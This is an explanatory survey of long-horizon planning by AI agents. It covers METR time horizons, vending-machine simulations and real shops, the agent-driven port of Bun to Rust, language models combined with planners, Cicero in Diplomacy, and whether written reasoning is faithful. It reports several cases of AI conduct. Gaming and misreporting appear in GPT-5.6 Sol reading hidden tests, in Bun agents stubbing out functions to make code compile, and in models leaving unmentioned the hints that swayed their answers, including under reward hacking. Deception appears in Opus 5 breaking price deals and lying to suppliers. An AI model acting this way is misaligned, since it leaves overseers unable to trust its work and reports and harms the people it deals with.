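METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the other times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses expert estimates instead. An agent then attempts every task six times, and a program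 checks the results. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's success rates, which we can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which P is one half. If H is two hours and β is 1, the agent should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

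A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. The people timed are new to the task, and an employee who knew the code would probably need less time. METR excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks. A more typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, so the agent has to keep revising its plan.

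### From minutes to hours

According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The first four values in the table come from that update. In March, METR corrected a calculation mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

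| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (2026) | at least 16 hours |

The latest values are the least certain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the uncertainty is high because the set contains few very long tasks, and the human times for those tasks are more often guesses. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound.

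Horizons are much shorter when higher reliability is required. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR's report, cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, at most a quarter of its 50% horizon.

If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, as the simplest argument about compounding errors assumes, GPT-5's 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. The actual figure was lower, probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, failed all six attempts at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures were therefore not random slips.

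The 80% horizon can be misleading because it comes from a curve with only two parameters. METR (2026) points out that if a model improves only on the hardest tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the model's 80% horizon.

#### How much the numbers depend on the tasks

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. It found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The jump from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet covers nearly all of the range from two to 30 minutes, so the table exaggerates progress in those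 two years relative to progress since.

The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler included that uncertainty throughout METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual models' time horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. METR's data are therefore better evidence that models are improving quickly than that any one model can do 12 hours of work.

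A model's horizon may also reflect training on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* argues that only 14 tasks covered the lengths that mattered most at the time, and that most were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning jobs, the kinds of work AI companies train their models to do. Getting one or two more of those tasks right would noticeably raise a model's horizon. This is a good reason not to treat the horizon as a measure of general planning ability, though it matters less to someone who wants an agent for those jobs.

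### When the agent cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with its ReAct harness. In one task, the model submitted intermediate versions containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gives Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. If the attempts count as successes, the horizon is over 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but then several of the most informative long tasks have no data, and the interval runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

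METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest is the most useful to someone who wants the work done, because a program that passes its tests by reading them is worthless to them. That figure may still understate Sol's ability, since we can't tell whether Sol would have found an honest solution in the attempts where it cheated. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats.

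OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Judgement and office work

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks are far longer than the old ones, and some depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

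Designing a test requires more open-ended planning than repairing a program, because the agent has to decide what is worth measuring and has no error messages to work from. It also takes taste and knowledge of the field, so poor planning alone can't explain these failures.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures would put the agents' 50% horizon on this work at roughly two or three hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour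 research tasks* adds that agents still struggle to plan experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Ramez Naam, a critic of fast AI forecasts, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in practice. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's results to current models gives 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure.

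Part of this gap arises because the human times come from different people. METR's professionals start with no background, and Naam mentions an estimate that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark horizons would be three or four times too long. The size of the gap is also uncertain because Naam infers the current METR horizons from another index of model ability. Still, he seems right in his main point that METR's older tasks are tidier than office work, with clear instructions and a program to check the answer. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

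### A year of vending machines

Someone running a business gets less guidance than a programmer with a test suite, and a bad order in March may not show up in the accounts until May. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built the Vending-Bench simulation to find out whether agents stay coherent under these conditions.

*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes the current version, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt if it misses the fee for ten days. It searches for suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, orders stock and sets prices. Sales vary with the price, the weather and the season. Some suppliers overcharge or deliver late, and others go out of business.

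One run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The agent can see only about 69,000 tokens of these messages at once, so it depends on its own notes and reminders for anything older. The score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI.

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published the original version in 2025 with a human baseline from one person, who played for five hours without preparation and finished with $844 in cash and inventory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907. Outscoring one beginner does not show that the models were good at business.

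Even the better models had runs that failed. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, and failed to restock the machine. It eventually decided to close the business, which the simulation doesn't allow, and when the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to report a crime to the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the model's context filled up, so forgetting alone can't explain them. The models had trouble recovering from a mistaken assumption, much as later models got stuck in loops on Wikipedia after a route had failed.

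Andon Labs reports that newer models stay coherent for longer but still don't analyse the business well enough to make as much money as they could. The company calculated that a good strategy in the second version would make about $63,000 in the year.

In mid-2026, Andon Labs had three models run competing simulated vending machines on the same San Francisco street and let them email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This is less than a fifth of $63,000, although nearby rivals would lower anybody's profits.

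GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the others and soon sold below it. Opus 5 agreed to fix prices while secretly cutting its own, broke 11 agreements in total and lied to suppliers. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) claims that Opus 5 won only because of this behaviour, but showing that would require a comparison with runs in which it kept its word. Price-fixing doesn't guarantee a good result. Distill Intelligence, a site that collects company news, reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in most of its runs and still did poorly.

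Agreeing to a price and then undercutting it is profitable only if the other side keeps to the deal, so these tactics are some evidence that the models anticipate their rivals' behaviour. The models may also have learned them from the many accounts of broken cartels in their training text.

### Real shops

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, while people at Andon Labs refill the machines for a fee.

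The best-documented of these trials is Project Vend, a shop in Anthropic's office run by a version of Claude. In its June 2025 account of the first phase, Anthropic reports that the agent could find suppliers for unusual requests but lost money. For example, it gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, the agent agreed and announced a plan to end the discounts, but offered them again within days. The agents that learned CircleCat had the same weakness, writing down sensible advice and then not following it.

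Project Vend's second phase went better, but IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that this phase introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and additional roles all at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better planning by the model.

### Porting Bun to Rust

Agents have had more success on a large software project with close supervision. Bun is a popular set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error automatically. The work took 11 days, according to his *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). The agents ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.

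At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel. Sumner made the main planning decisions, though he didn't write the translation by hand.

| Stage | What Sumner decided | What the agents worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | To translate everything at once, keep the old design and tidy up later | |
| Preparation | How to carry over common patterns, in a three-hour discussion with Claude | A written guide, and a proposal for when each piece of data should be freed from memory |
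| Translation | To try three files first, with one agent writing, two reviewing and one making corrections | How to translate each of the 1,448 files |
| Compiling | To divide the code into about 100 units and fix each in turn | Where to put code that tied units together, and how to fix about 16,000 errors |
| Testing | To get simple commands working first, then local tests, then the full test suite on every platform | What caused each failure and how to repair it |

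The agents did some of the problem-solving. Dividing the code into units revealed circular dependencies, where two parts each needed the other. Sumner had the agents work out where the code should go, write this up as a plan and carry it out. They also wrote the scripts that organised their work, though he told them what each script should achieve.

Several plans went wrong, and Sumner usually noticed and changed the instructions. Two minutes into the full translation, agents began undoing one another's changes, so he changed the script to block the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for the code to compile, agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify doubtful workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He spent most of the 11 days watching the output for problems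 like these. The port is therefore good evidence that agents can carry out a plan over many days, but much weaker evidence that they can notice and fix problems with it without human help.

The project also suited the agents unusually well. The old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks that didn't depend on the programming language. The agents could use it to check whether a change had worked, as a language model can when a validator checks its plan. On the first full test run, 972 files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed, with none deleted or skipped.

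The tests missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, features that worked before the port and broke after it, all of which his team has since fixed. In one case, an agent had temporarily set the size of a block of memory to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would supply the right number. No later phase did, and large projects crashed. Deferring a step and never returning to it is a typical failure of planning over long periods, and here it took a bug report to reveal it.

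The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, but nobody has tried the port by hand. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger outside Anthropic, confirmed that the result is in use by searching his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and finding a version of Bun newer than the last one written in Zig.

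Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't mean Claude has a time horizon of three working years. METR's horizons apply to tasks that are hard to divide and that an agent completes without help, whereas Sumner divided most of this project into files, errors and failing tests that separate agents could handle.

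## Language models combined with planners and game-playing algorithms

The agents that translated Bun could run a test suite after every change, so the result depended partly on the tests. Similarly, when a language model works with a symbolic planner or a game-playing program, the score measures the whole system, which makes each part's contribution hard to determine. The most informative studies remove one part, repeat the test and measure how much performance drops.

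### Requests translated into PDDL

In *LLM+P* (2023), Liu, Jiang and colleagues used the language model only as a translator. For the truck problem, a person first writes the PDDL domain, and a user then describes the delivery in English. Given a worked example, the model translates that description into a PDDL problem that lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. The planner Fast Downward then chooses the actions, and the model translates the resulting plan into English.

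With GPT-4 as the translator, the system solved 90% of the Blocksworld problems, compared with at most 30% for GPT-4 alone. Without a worked example in the prompt, the system solved none. It also failed on every problem in Floortile, where robots paint a grid of tiles, mainly because the translations left out which tiles were next to each other.

Newer models can translate much longer descriptions into PDDL. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three models on Blocksworld problems with up to 100 blocks. When planning alone, each model solved at most 20% of the 30-block problems. As a translator, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% at every size. However, the planner ran out of time on the larger problems, so the researchers counted a problem as solved if the PDDL matched a reference file. The 100% therefore measures translation accuracy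 rather than success in finding plans. The poor results at 30 blocks also don't apply to the strongest models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro alone solved most of Corrêa and colleagues' Blocksworld tasks, which have up to 477 blocks.

Those descriptions listed the facts one by one, so each sentence became a line of PDDL. A warehouse manager is more likely to say that there are 10,000 crates and that the even-numbered ones are in one stack, which takes tens of thousands of lines of PDDL. Translators did worse on such compressed descriptions in some domains. In Childsnack, the two stronger models got 80% and 90% right with 300 children but couldn't finish with 1,000. Jiang, Huang and colleagues largely solved the problem by having the model write a short Python program that prints the PDDL.

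The choice of formal language also matters. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave models lists of 5 to 100 jobs, each with a duration and a set of jobs that had to finish first, and asked for the quickest schedule. Models planning alone scored 96% on the shortest lists but only 5% on the longest. Models that translated the list for CP-SAT, a solver for scheduling and similar problems, still scored 83% on the longest. But models that translated it into PDDL2.1, a version of PDDL with durations, averaged only 5%. Their PDDL2.1 files contained about 10% of the dependencies and 1% of the goals, so the planner was mostly solving a different problem.

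This result is weak evidence about search, because these lists don't limit how many jobs can run at once. The quickest schedule starts each job as soon as the jobs that must precede it have finished, and a few lines of code can compute it. The models that planned alone were losing track of a long list. The translators also had up to three chances to rewrite their files. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) defends this practice, arguing that checking syntax takes almost no resources, unlike checking a plan.

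In kitchen tasks with limited equipment, the CP-SAT translators scored 98.8%. Their score fell to 46.1% when new orders or breakdowns interrupted the work, but recovered to 84.5% when the model changed only the constraints that the event affected.

### Valid plans for the wrong problem

LLM+P needs a person to write the rules of the domain. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to write these rules too, from descriptions that name the actions but don't give their preconditions or effects. The agent edits its PDDL files, checks their syntax and runs Fast Downward. It can also show the resulting plan to a critic, which is a second call to the same kind of model. The critic sees the English description but not the PDDL. A separate simulator then tests the final plan.

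The table shows how many of 106 problems each version solved with DeepSeek V4 Flash. In Ring and Peg, a domain the researchers invented, a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs.

| | All 106 problems | Ring and Peg (30) | Other domains (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95 | 28 | 67 |
| Without the critic | 73 | 12 | 61 |
| Without any feedback | 68 | 11 | 57 |
| Same tools in a fixed order | 60 | 14 | 46 |
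| Model planning alone | 79 | 29 | 50 |

Without the critic, the model and the planner together did worse than the model alone, entirely because of Ring and Peg. The model's PDDL often omitted the rule that a ring can't move while another ring is on top of it, so Fast Downward found plans that were valid under the PDDL but pulled rings out from underneath others. When the model planned alone, it evidently followed this rule without having to write it down. In the other domains, the planner clearly helped even without the critic.

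Each version ran only once, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance. The results also depend heavily on the model. The full system solved 65 problems with Gemma 4 31B and none with Llama 4 Scout, which rarely wrote PDDL that a planner could read.

Training can improve how well a language model translates descriptions into PDDL. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of descriptions and PDDL problems. The share of the model's readable files for which Fast Downward found a plan rose from 9.7% to 80.1%. Sending the planner's error messages back to the fine-tuned model raised this only to 80.7%. With GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuning lowered the share from 37.5% to 29.7%, and the error messages brought it back to 37.6%. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) instead uses the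 planner's feedback as the reward in reinforcement learning.

A solvable file may still describe the wrong task. For example, if a model leaves out a road and the planner finds no route, the model could make the file solvable by adding the missing road or by inventing one that doesn't exist. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the plans with those for the reference files, and report 81.2% agreement for the fine-tuned Llama model with feedback. This figure is only a rough guide, because it is slightly higher than the share of files the planner could solve, which should be impossible under their definitions.

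### Solving the problem while translating it

A language model that translates a problem for a solver may work out the answer in a long reasoning trace before the solver starts. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 2,000 outputs from three reasoning models. The problems involved calendars, itineraries, logic puzzles and Blocksworld. The prompt told the models to write a program in Python, in PDDL or for the constraint solver Z3 that would find the answer, and not to solve the problem in the trace.

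In 85% of the traces, the model tried out or ruled out possible answers anyway, which used 24% of all reasoning tokens. Most of those traces reached a complete answer. Of the complete answers that the researchers could check, 2% were wrong for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11% for Qwen3.8-27B and 13% for GPT-OSS-120B, so the models hardly needed a solver on many of these problems.

Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 took at least part of the answer from the trace, and 47 of those just printed it. When the answer in the trace was wrong, all 19 programs that printed it failed, while 32% of the programs that searched independently still found a correct answer. When the answer in the trace was right, both kinds nearly always passed, so checking only the output would count copied answers as ones the solver had computed.

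To separate the contributions of the trace and the program, Amonkar and colleagues replaced every time, place and duration with a placeholder and supplied the real values only when the program ran. The model could no longer solve the problem in its trace, and the amount of solver-like text fell by 97%. Accuracy didn't fall, and may have risen slightly. So the program could solve the calendar and itinerary problems they tested without help from the trace.

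The behaviour was much rarer when models wrote PDDL for Blocksworld, where it made up about 4% of the text. This may be partly because the prompts already included a correct problem file.

### Proposals checked by a verifier

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed a different arrangement in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. The language model writes a complete plan, and one or more critics check it. A validator such as VAL might report that the fourth action is impossible because the truck isn't in Paris. The system adds this message to the prompt and has the model write another plan, repeating the process until a plan passes every critic's check or the attempts run out. Other critics, which may themselves be language models, can judge things that are hard to formalise, such as whether a travel plan suits the traveller.

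GPT-4 solved 82% of a sample of Blocksworld problems with up to 15 rounds of feedback, compared with about 34% in one attempt. Even with feedback, it solved only about a tenth of the disguised problems.

Some of the gain on ordinary problems comes from having more attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of being valid, a validator will find at least one valid plan in k attempts with probability

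1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.34 and k = 15, the chance of at least one success is 99.8%. GPT-4's 82% is lower because the problems aren't equally hard, and GPT-4 probably had almost no chance of solving some of them however often it tried.

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) separated the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts. GPT-4's performance collapsed when it judged its own answers, but improved greatly when a reliable verifier judged them. Most of the improvement remained when GPT-4 was just asked again, without the explanation. In those experiments, the verifier helped mainly by recognising correct answers.

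PDDLCoder's critic is also a language model, and without it the system solved 22 fewer problems. So the finding that models can't usefully criticise plans doesn't hold for every newer model. But the critic still can't replace a validator. With Gemma 4, which often failed to detect errors, PDDLCoder ended with a plan that didn't work on 31 of the 106 problems.

### Heuristics written by a model

A model can also improve the planner itself. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked models to write a heuristic in Python for each of eight domains. The prompt contained the PDDL domain, two example tasks, heuristics for two other domains and a list of common mistakes, and the model answered it 25 times. The researchers ran all 25 heuristics on training tasks, kept the one that solved the most, and used it to guide the search on every new task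 in the domain.

DeepSeek-R1's heuristic for Blocksworld looks at each block that the goal mentions and checks whether it is on the right block or on the table as required. For every misplaced block, it adds

2 · (number of blocks on top + 1)

In the PlanBench example, a yellow block stands on an orange one, and the orange block has to go on a red one. Only the orange block is misplaced, and it has one block on top of it, so the model's heuristic gives 2 · (1 + 1) = 4, the length of the shortest plan. FF's general heuristic gives 3, because it treats the hand as still empty after the yellow block is lifted and doesn't count putting that block down. The model's heuristic is wrong in other positions. For instance, it ignores blocks on top of the destination and can count the same obstructing block several times.

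The comparison used Pyperplan, a simple planner written in Python, and changed only the heuristic. Pyperplan solved 120 of 720 test tasks without heuristic guidance, 243 with FF's heuristic and 373 with heuristics generated by DeepSeek-R1. Blocksworld and Spanner account for 82 of the 130 tasks gained over FF. In Floortile, Pyperplan solved 4 tasks with the generated heuristic and 10 with FF's.

Pyperplan with DeepSeek-R1's heuristics also beat six standard heuristics in Fast Downward, the best of which solved 324 tasks, even though Fast Downward's code runs much faster. It roughly matched the best method for learning heuristics from solved tasks, which solved 371. Generating all 200 candidate heuristics with DeepSeek-R1 cost about $6, and solving a task requires no further calls to the model. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies the same idea to problems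 with numerical quantities, where it often matches the leading planners.

In a later study, Corrêa and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 alone on 360 new tasks from the same domains and size ranges, and it solved 44%. Pyperplan with the heuristics solved 52% of the older set, on which they hadn't tested the model alone. The difference varies by domain. With the heuristics, Pyperplan solved every task in the elevator domain Miconic, where the model alone solved 60%, but only 24% in Childsnack, where the model alone solved 73%. Because the two sets contain different tasks, only the large gaps mean much.

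### Models inside a search

A language model can help during the search by suggesting an action or an intermediate state. *Inspire or Predict?* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares both ideas using a method that first splits a problem into subgoals. The planner Fast Downward solves each subgoal in turn, and the system calls DeepSeek-R1 only when the planner gets stuck. The study also tests a version that splits the problem but never calls the model.

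| | Blocksworld (50) | Logistics (42) | Depot (22) | Mystery, disguised (30) | Total (144) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 26 | 17 | 5 | 15 | 63 |
| With subgoals, no model | 40 | 42 | 15 | 15 | 112 |
| With subgoals, model picks actions | 37 | 42 | 17 | 15 | 111 |
| With subgoals, model picks halfway points | 49 | 42 | 19 | 15 | 125 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 35 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 52 |
| GPT-5 alone | 50 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 69 |
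| RAP | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Splitting the problem into subgoals added 49 solved problems, and the model added at most another 13. Without the middle version to separate these effects, a reader could easily have credited the model with all 62. The baseline is also weak, because Fast Downward had to find a shortest plan within three minutes, while the other methods could return any valid plan. Fast Downward would probably have solved many more problems with a faster setting that accepts longer plans.

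RAP gives the language model a larger role, using its judgements to guide Monte Carlo tree search. This search repeatedly follows a promising line of moves, evaluates where it leads and updates its estimates of how good those moves are. RAP solved only two of 144 problems, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the many model calls it uses on unpromising states.

Tree search has worked much better in board games. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) describes a language model trained on chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting position), Connect Four and Hex. The model learned to track the board, list the legal moves and estimate how good each one is. In external search, ordinary code runs Monte Carlo tree search and gets the positions and evaluations from the model, without a game engine.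 For internal search, the researchers trained the model to write a small search tree as text and then choose a move, in one response.

Both kinds of search made the model stronger. With external search it reached grandmaster level in chess while examining far fewer positions than conventional engines. The comparison isolates the value of search well, but the model had specialised training for these games, unlike RAP's general-purpose model. Search uses evaluations to choose which options to explore, so it helps far more when they are accurate. This would also explain why Tree of Thoughts, which relied on a general model's own scores, lowered success in most of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' tests.

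### Cicero and Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War. Before every turn, the players negotiate in private, and then they all reveal their moves at once. A player usually needs an ally's support to take territory, but allies can break their promises.

Meta's program Cicero played this game by joining a language model to a planner. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*. Before it sends a message, Cicero goes through these steps:

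1. A model trained on human games predicts each player's likely moves from the board and the conversation so far.
2. The planner adjusts these predictions, making moves more likely if they would benefit the player who makes them.
3. Cicero chooses its own best moves against the adjusted predictions. It also picks moves for the recipient of the message that would help Cicero and that the recipient might plausibly agree to. Together, these moves are the message's intents.
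4. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes a message that fits the board, the conversation and the intents.
5. Filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the intents or would damage Cicero's position.

In the second step, the planner gives each possible move a probability proportional to

(probability that a person would play it) × exp(value / λ)

The value is the move's expected result for the player. A large λ keeps the prediction close to human habits. Suppose people in England's position support France 80% of the time and attack it 20% of the time, and attacking is worth 0.05 more to England. With λ = 0.1, the predicted chance of an attack rises from 20% to about 29%. A planner built on the assumption that opponents always choose the highest-value move would predict an attack every time and miss many chances to cooperate.

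Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 14.3% for an equal share among seven players. It ranked in the top 10% of players who took part in more than one game. Cicero wrote messages to match its current plan, so they were generally truthful when sent, but it could later change the plan and break promises it had made.

The league results don't show how much the messages contributed. Another Meta program, Diplodocus, used a similar planner to play the game without messages. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), two versions of Diplodocus played a 200-game tournament with 62 people, and both had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. So the planning could beat most people without any language. In *More Victories,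 Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran about two dozen further games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed its opponents but was poor at persuading and deceiving them, and they concluded that it wins mainly through strategy.

Later agents play Diplomacy with only a language model and a harness. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) found that general-purpose models can complete full games, including the negotiations, without special training, and that larger models do better. The models played against one another, so the results don't show how they would do against people or Cicero. *Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) adds a memory of past games, which the agent builds by playing against itself, and reports that the agent beat Cicero in games between programs.

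*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports outperforming Cicero in the version of Diplomacy without messages, using a language model fine-tuned on 1.5% as much data as Cicero needed. This suggests that training can put much of the strategy into the model's own weights. But none of these three studies repeats Cicero's test against people, so that test remains the best evidence of strong play with negotiation.

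### Whether stronger models still need a planner

Aghzal and colleagues argued in early 2025 that language models were poorly suited to planning on their own but very useful when combined with other methods. The first claim is now much less convincing, because Gemini 3.1 Pro alone roughly matches the best planners on Corrêa and colleagues' 360 competition-style tasks.

Language models can still add to what planners solve, because the two tend to succeed in different domains. Based on the best score in each domain from those results, Gemini and the three planners together would solve at least 282 tasks, compared with 253 for the planners without Gemini. This combination runs all four systems on the same PDDL and keeps any plan that passes the validator, so it needs no translation or clever search.

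Better models also translate and critique better, as the range from 0 to 95 problems in Laule and colleagues' tests shows. A stronger model can therefore raise a combined system's score as well as its own. The case for keeping the planner is strongest when someone needs a guarantee, and the designs differ in what they can guarantee.

| What the model does | What a mistake by the model can cause | What the system still guarantees |
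|---|---|---|
| Translates the request | A plan for the wrong problem | The plan is valid for the file the model wrote |
| Proposes plans to a validator | Rejected plans and wasted attempts | Every accepted plan is valid under the validator's rules |
| Writes a heuristic | A slow or failed search | Every plan is valid under the PDDL supplied |
| Evaluates game positions | A weak or illegal move | Nothing |

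When a language model writes a heuristic, its mistakes can't make a plan invalid, because the search checks every action against the PDDL description of the task. But the mistakes can stop the search from finding a plan. For example, DeepSeek-R1's heuristic for the Spanner domain assumes that the agent is called Bob, as it was in the examples. If a task used another name, the heuristic would rate every state as a dead end.

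A translator's mistakes are more dangerous because the planner cannot detect them, so someone still has to check that the file describes the real task. For a large task, the file might run to thousands of lines, and checking it could take longer than checking the plan.

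## Whether the written reasoning is the planning

A language agent usually writes out some reasoning before it acts, and this reasoning seems to be a record of its planning. Three things can vary independently: whether writing the reasoning improves the plan, whether the reasoning is correct, and whether it describes what caused the action.

Suppose the agent with the truck writes that it should load the package now because the roads will be busy after noon, and then loads it. Loading is the right action, but the claim about traffic may be false, and the agent may have loaded first only because an example in its prompt did. Writing the reasoning may still have helped, for instance by keeping the package's location in the text that the model reads before its next action.

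The evidence that writing out their reasoning helps models is strong. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, for example, reasoning models could add far more numbers in one response than models that answered directly. When a task has formal rules, a program can check whether the written reasoning is correct. Finding out what caused an action is harder, because the cause lies in the network's internal calculations and researchers have to infer it from experiments.

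### Hints that go unmentioned

Many tests of faithfulness add something that could influence the model's answer. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint is probably the reason, and faithful written reasoning should mention it.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models acknowledge hints that influence their answers, using six kinds of hint and questions from MMLU and GPQA, two standard exam collections. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit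 hints for reward, they mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

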